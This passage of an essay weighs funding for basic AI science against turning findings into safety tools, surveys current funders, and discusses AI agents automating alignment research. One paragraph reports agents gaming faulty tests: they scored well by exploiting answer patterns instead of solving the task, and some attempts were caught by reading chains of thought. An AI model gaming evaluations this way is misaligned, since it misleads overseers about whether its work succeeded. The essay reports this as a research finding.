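Funding the science and funding the people who repurpose it could both help companies build more powerful systems. Adding $10 million to a $10 billion field speeds it up by about 0.1%, or nine hours a year. Christiano's and Habryka's guesses at how much RLHF and ChatGPT sped up AI ranged from a few days to 16 weeks. Successfully turning one finding into a safety tool may therefore speed up AI far more than a general science grant does. RLHF, the tool most useful to companies, is also the one people blame most for speeding up AI.

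Strong commercial demand for a tool is a warning sign for funders, because a grant for it adds less to safety and does more to help the industry. The same applies to science. Research on what a trained model represents is more likely to help people check the model than research on why some training procedures learn faster, which will mostly help people train better models.

Curiosity has a mixed record here. When another commenter objected that curiosity had driven AI progress, Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that deep learning took off when the field set that goal aside to pursue higher scores. He admitted that it is easy to construct such a story in hindsight.

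Some grants now make the effect on capabilities part of the research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites work on training that improves a model's ability to defend computers more than its ability to attack them. The company suggests training a model on defensive skills and then measuring how much each ability improves. Researchers would also have to check that attackers couldn't easily bring out skills that the training had only suppressed.

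A funder could reasonably ask for a theory of change only when a project is likely to make AI more capable. The funder would then leave most curious researchers alone but still question those whose success could do harm.

### What funders pay for now

The biggest recent grant mostly funds science with a safety purpose. It went to Resolution, an alignment non-profit that Timaeus's leaders helped found. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it gets $108 million, and another $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called the grant the funder's biggest for technical AI safety (Pirate Wires, 2026).

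Resolution will spend the money on theorists and experimenters, AI systems that help with mathematical reasoning, and small and medium-sized experiments. It has ruled out large training runs. Part of its work adapts singular learning theory for safety, so the grant also pays for some repurposing. Resolution can pass on a small part of the money to outside researchers and shared infrastructure. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, which is very quick for such a sum and left little time to assess a disputed research programme.

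The same funder, Coefficient Giving, has invited technical safety research through an open call, its *Request for Proposals*, citing the risk of misaligned AI. Applicants need a safety purpose from the start, so the call suits people who repurpose findings and scientists who already know what problem they want to solve, but not someone who simply wants to know how a network works.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project supports independent research on reducing the risks from misaligned AI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution to the project. OpenAI says it wants to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies, as well as practical measures against these risks. This covers both the science and its translation into safety tools, and it specifies the purpose of the research but not the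 method.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit. FAR.AI will use the money to expand its research and help the field grow. Funding an organisation lets it move between science and translation without applying for a new grant each time. This helps translators, who can't know beforehand which findings will be worth borrowing.

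Industry money tends to have narrower aims. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million, set up in late 2023 by leading AI developers and philanthropists. Its grants have gone largely to evaluations, such as tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. This is directed safety work, and it funds little basic science. Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for its training service, for safety research on models whose weights are public. Its list of topics includes turning findings into safety tools, such as safeguards that survive further training, but also the scientific question of when and why narrow training changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas.

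Fellowships fund researchers before anyone knows what they will find. PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, comes closest to funding the scanning part of the formula. A proposal on the fundraising site Manifund sought money for "scouting of novel ideas by experienced researchers" with PIBBSS's support. Anthropic's fellowship programme focuses more on reworking and scaling, and produced persona vectors and natural language autoencoders.

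None of these programmes mainly funds machine learning research without a safety aim. Some funders are stricter. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a grantmaker who wants technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to AI far more intelligent than people. Funding a cheap misuse probe, or most of the tools in the six cases, would be hard to justify by that standard.

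The balance could shift soon. Resolution expects a large increase in donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If funding for translation grew tenfold while the science budget stayed the same, the ratio in the example would fall from 1,000 to 100. Qualified people would probably become scarce well before that, and more money would then mainly raise salaries unless some of it went to training translators.

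### When AI does the scanning

AI systems can already do part of the work of turning research findings into safety tools. Anthropic had its model Claude work on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, one at a time. For each one, Claude repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a smaller model and tested the result. Depending on the failure, Claude's methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result. Anthropic rejected any method that damaged the smaller model's measured general abilities.

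The methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen during its research and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 20 per cent for proposals from six experienced researchers. The researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their proposals after a test, while Claude submitted more than 150 attempts in one run. The best human proposal wasn't far behind Claude's best.

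In a harder trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had missed most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus. Sonnet's best method used just over 2,000 training examples. But Anthropic didn't test whether the improvement would last through a lot of further reinforcement learning, which a developer would need to know.

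Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents a single research problem. The task was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI that is cleverer than they are. They scored each method by

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the student is the strong model trained on the weak teacher's judgements, and the ceiling is how well it does when trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that is right 64.6 per cent of the time recovers 0.23 of the gap. That was the best score that two of the researchers reached in seven days of adjusting earlier methods. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

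In one method, which scored 0.93, the agents did what translators do and adapted a known tool, the probe, to a new purpose. They used it to look, without any labelled answers, for a direction in the strong model's activations that corresponded to truth. They then relied more on the weak teacher where the probe agreed with it.

Choosing ideas seems harder for AI systems than reworking them. When the nine agents picked their own approaches, they soon converged on a few directions. They improved faster and finished higher when people gave each one a different starting direction. In Anthropic's experiment, 98 per cent of the proposals for sycophancy used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, though Claude improved on it by using steering to produce cleaner examples. Neither experiment tested whether an AI system would notice that a paper on the visual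 cortex might help with superposition, the sort of connection a safety researcher is most likely to miss.

Scaling was also a problem. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers think they may have applied it badly, but the agents' ideas also tended to depend on peculiarities of the data and models used to develop them.

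Agents will exploit a faulty test as readily as they solve a problem. On a set of maths questions, Wen and colleagues' agents noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well without using the weak teacher. Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of its agents' work. It caught them partly by reading the agents' chains of thought, a method that is becoming less reliable.

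Suppose AI nevertheless makes scanning cheap. Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour. At that rate, scanning each of the 10,000 findings in the invented example for 100 hours would cost $22 million, little more than twice the original scanning budget. If every finding had the same 0.5 per cent chance of success, translators would get 50 tools instead of one. More scanning would then add nothing, but ten new findings would yield 0.05 tools on average, fifty times as many as before. New science would be scarcer than scanning, though a single grant to such a large field would still achieve little.

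Good tests would also become scarce. If 50 of the 10,000 findings work, a test that approves all 50 and 2 per cent of the others will pass 199 false tools along with the real ones. Wen and colleagues expect the main limit on alignment research to move from having and trying ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. This is a reason for funders to pay people to build good tests before paying for large-scale automated searching.

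It also strengthens Ngo's objection. He thought OpenAI's original work on weak supervision was unpromising because it stayed within the concepts of machine learning. Agents do well on the problem because it has a clear score, and problems with clear scores are the ones that machine learning already describes well. Automation could therefore produce many more tools for familiar problems without making progress on less familiar ones.

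### Short forecasts and slow science

AI is speeding up research in general. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, which is usually the first step in repurposing a finding. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Anthropic's own estimate is that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026).

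The evaluation organisation METR has examined the effect from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main finding that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

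Faster research helps safety only if AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the rest. If everything runs at twice the speed, a safety tool that would have taken ten years takes five, but so does a dangerous system that would have taken ten. Resolution argues that theory offers a chance of speeding up safety research more, since researchers can check theoretical work against the truth in more ways than they can check an experiment that only raises a score. If that is right, some of the slowest science could speed up the most. Outsiders may eventually be able to see whether companies put their own AI researchers to work on safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate their computing power.

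Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon still weaken the case for work whose benefits come late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both how likely each forecast is and how much good a strategy would do if that forecast came true. Suppose, as an invented example, that a translation grant is worth 10 units if advanced AI arrives in two years and 4 if it arrives in fifteen, while a grant for slow science is worth 1 and 15 in the same two cases. If the two forecasts are equally likely, the science grant is slightly better, with an expected value of 8 units against 7. The translation grant is better if the chance of early arrival is above 55 per cent.

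A late arrival would also leave time for AI to change. Tools that translators have adapted to today's language models might not work on a different kind of system, but an understanding of learning in general might still apply. The DeepMind team accepts this in principle but doubts that anyone can tell which results will carry over. It suggests favouring subjects that have stayed relevant across several kinds of network, such as superposition.

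Slow science could be worth something even if advanced AI arrives before it is finished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that future AI researchers could take over an incomplete line of work, and that without it people would have to depend more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This is a good reply to the claim that such research is worthless if advanced AI is coming soon, but it doesn't show that the research is better than a monitor that works next month. In the example, if the handover raised the science grant's value under early arrival from 1 unit to 4, the break-even chance of early arrival would rise from 55 to about 65 per cent.

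A well-described problem would be much easier for an AI system to take over than a pile of half-finished proofs. A funder of slow science could therefore ask researchers to write down, as they go, which questions remain open, which approaches have failed and what test a correct answer would have to pass.
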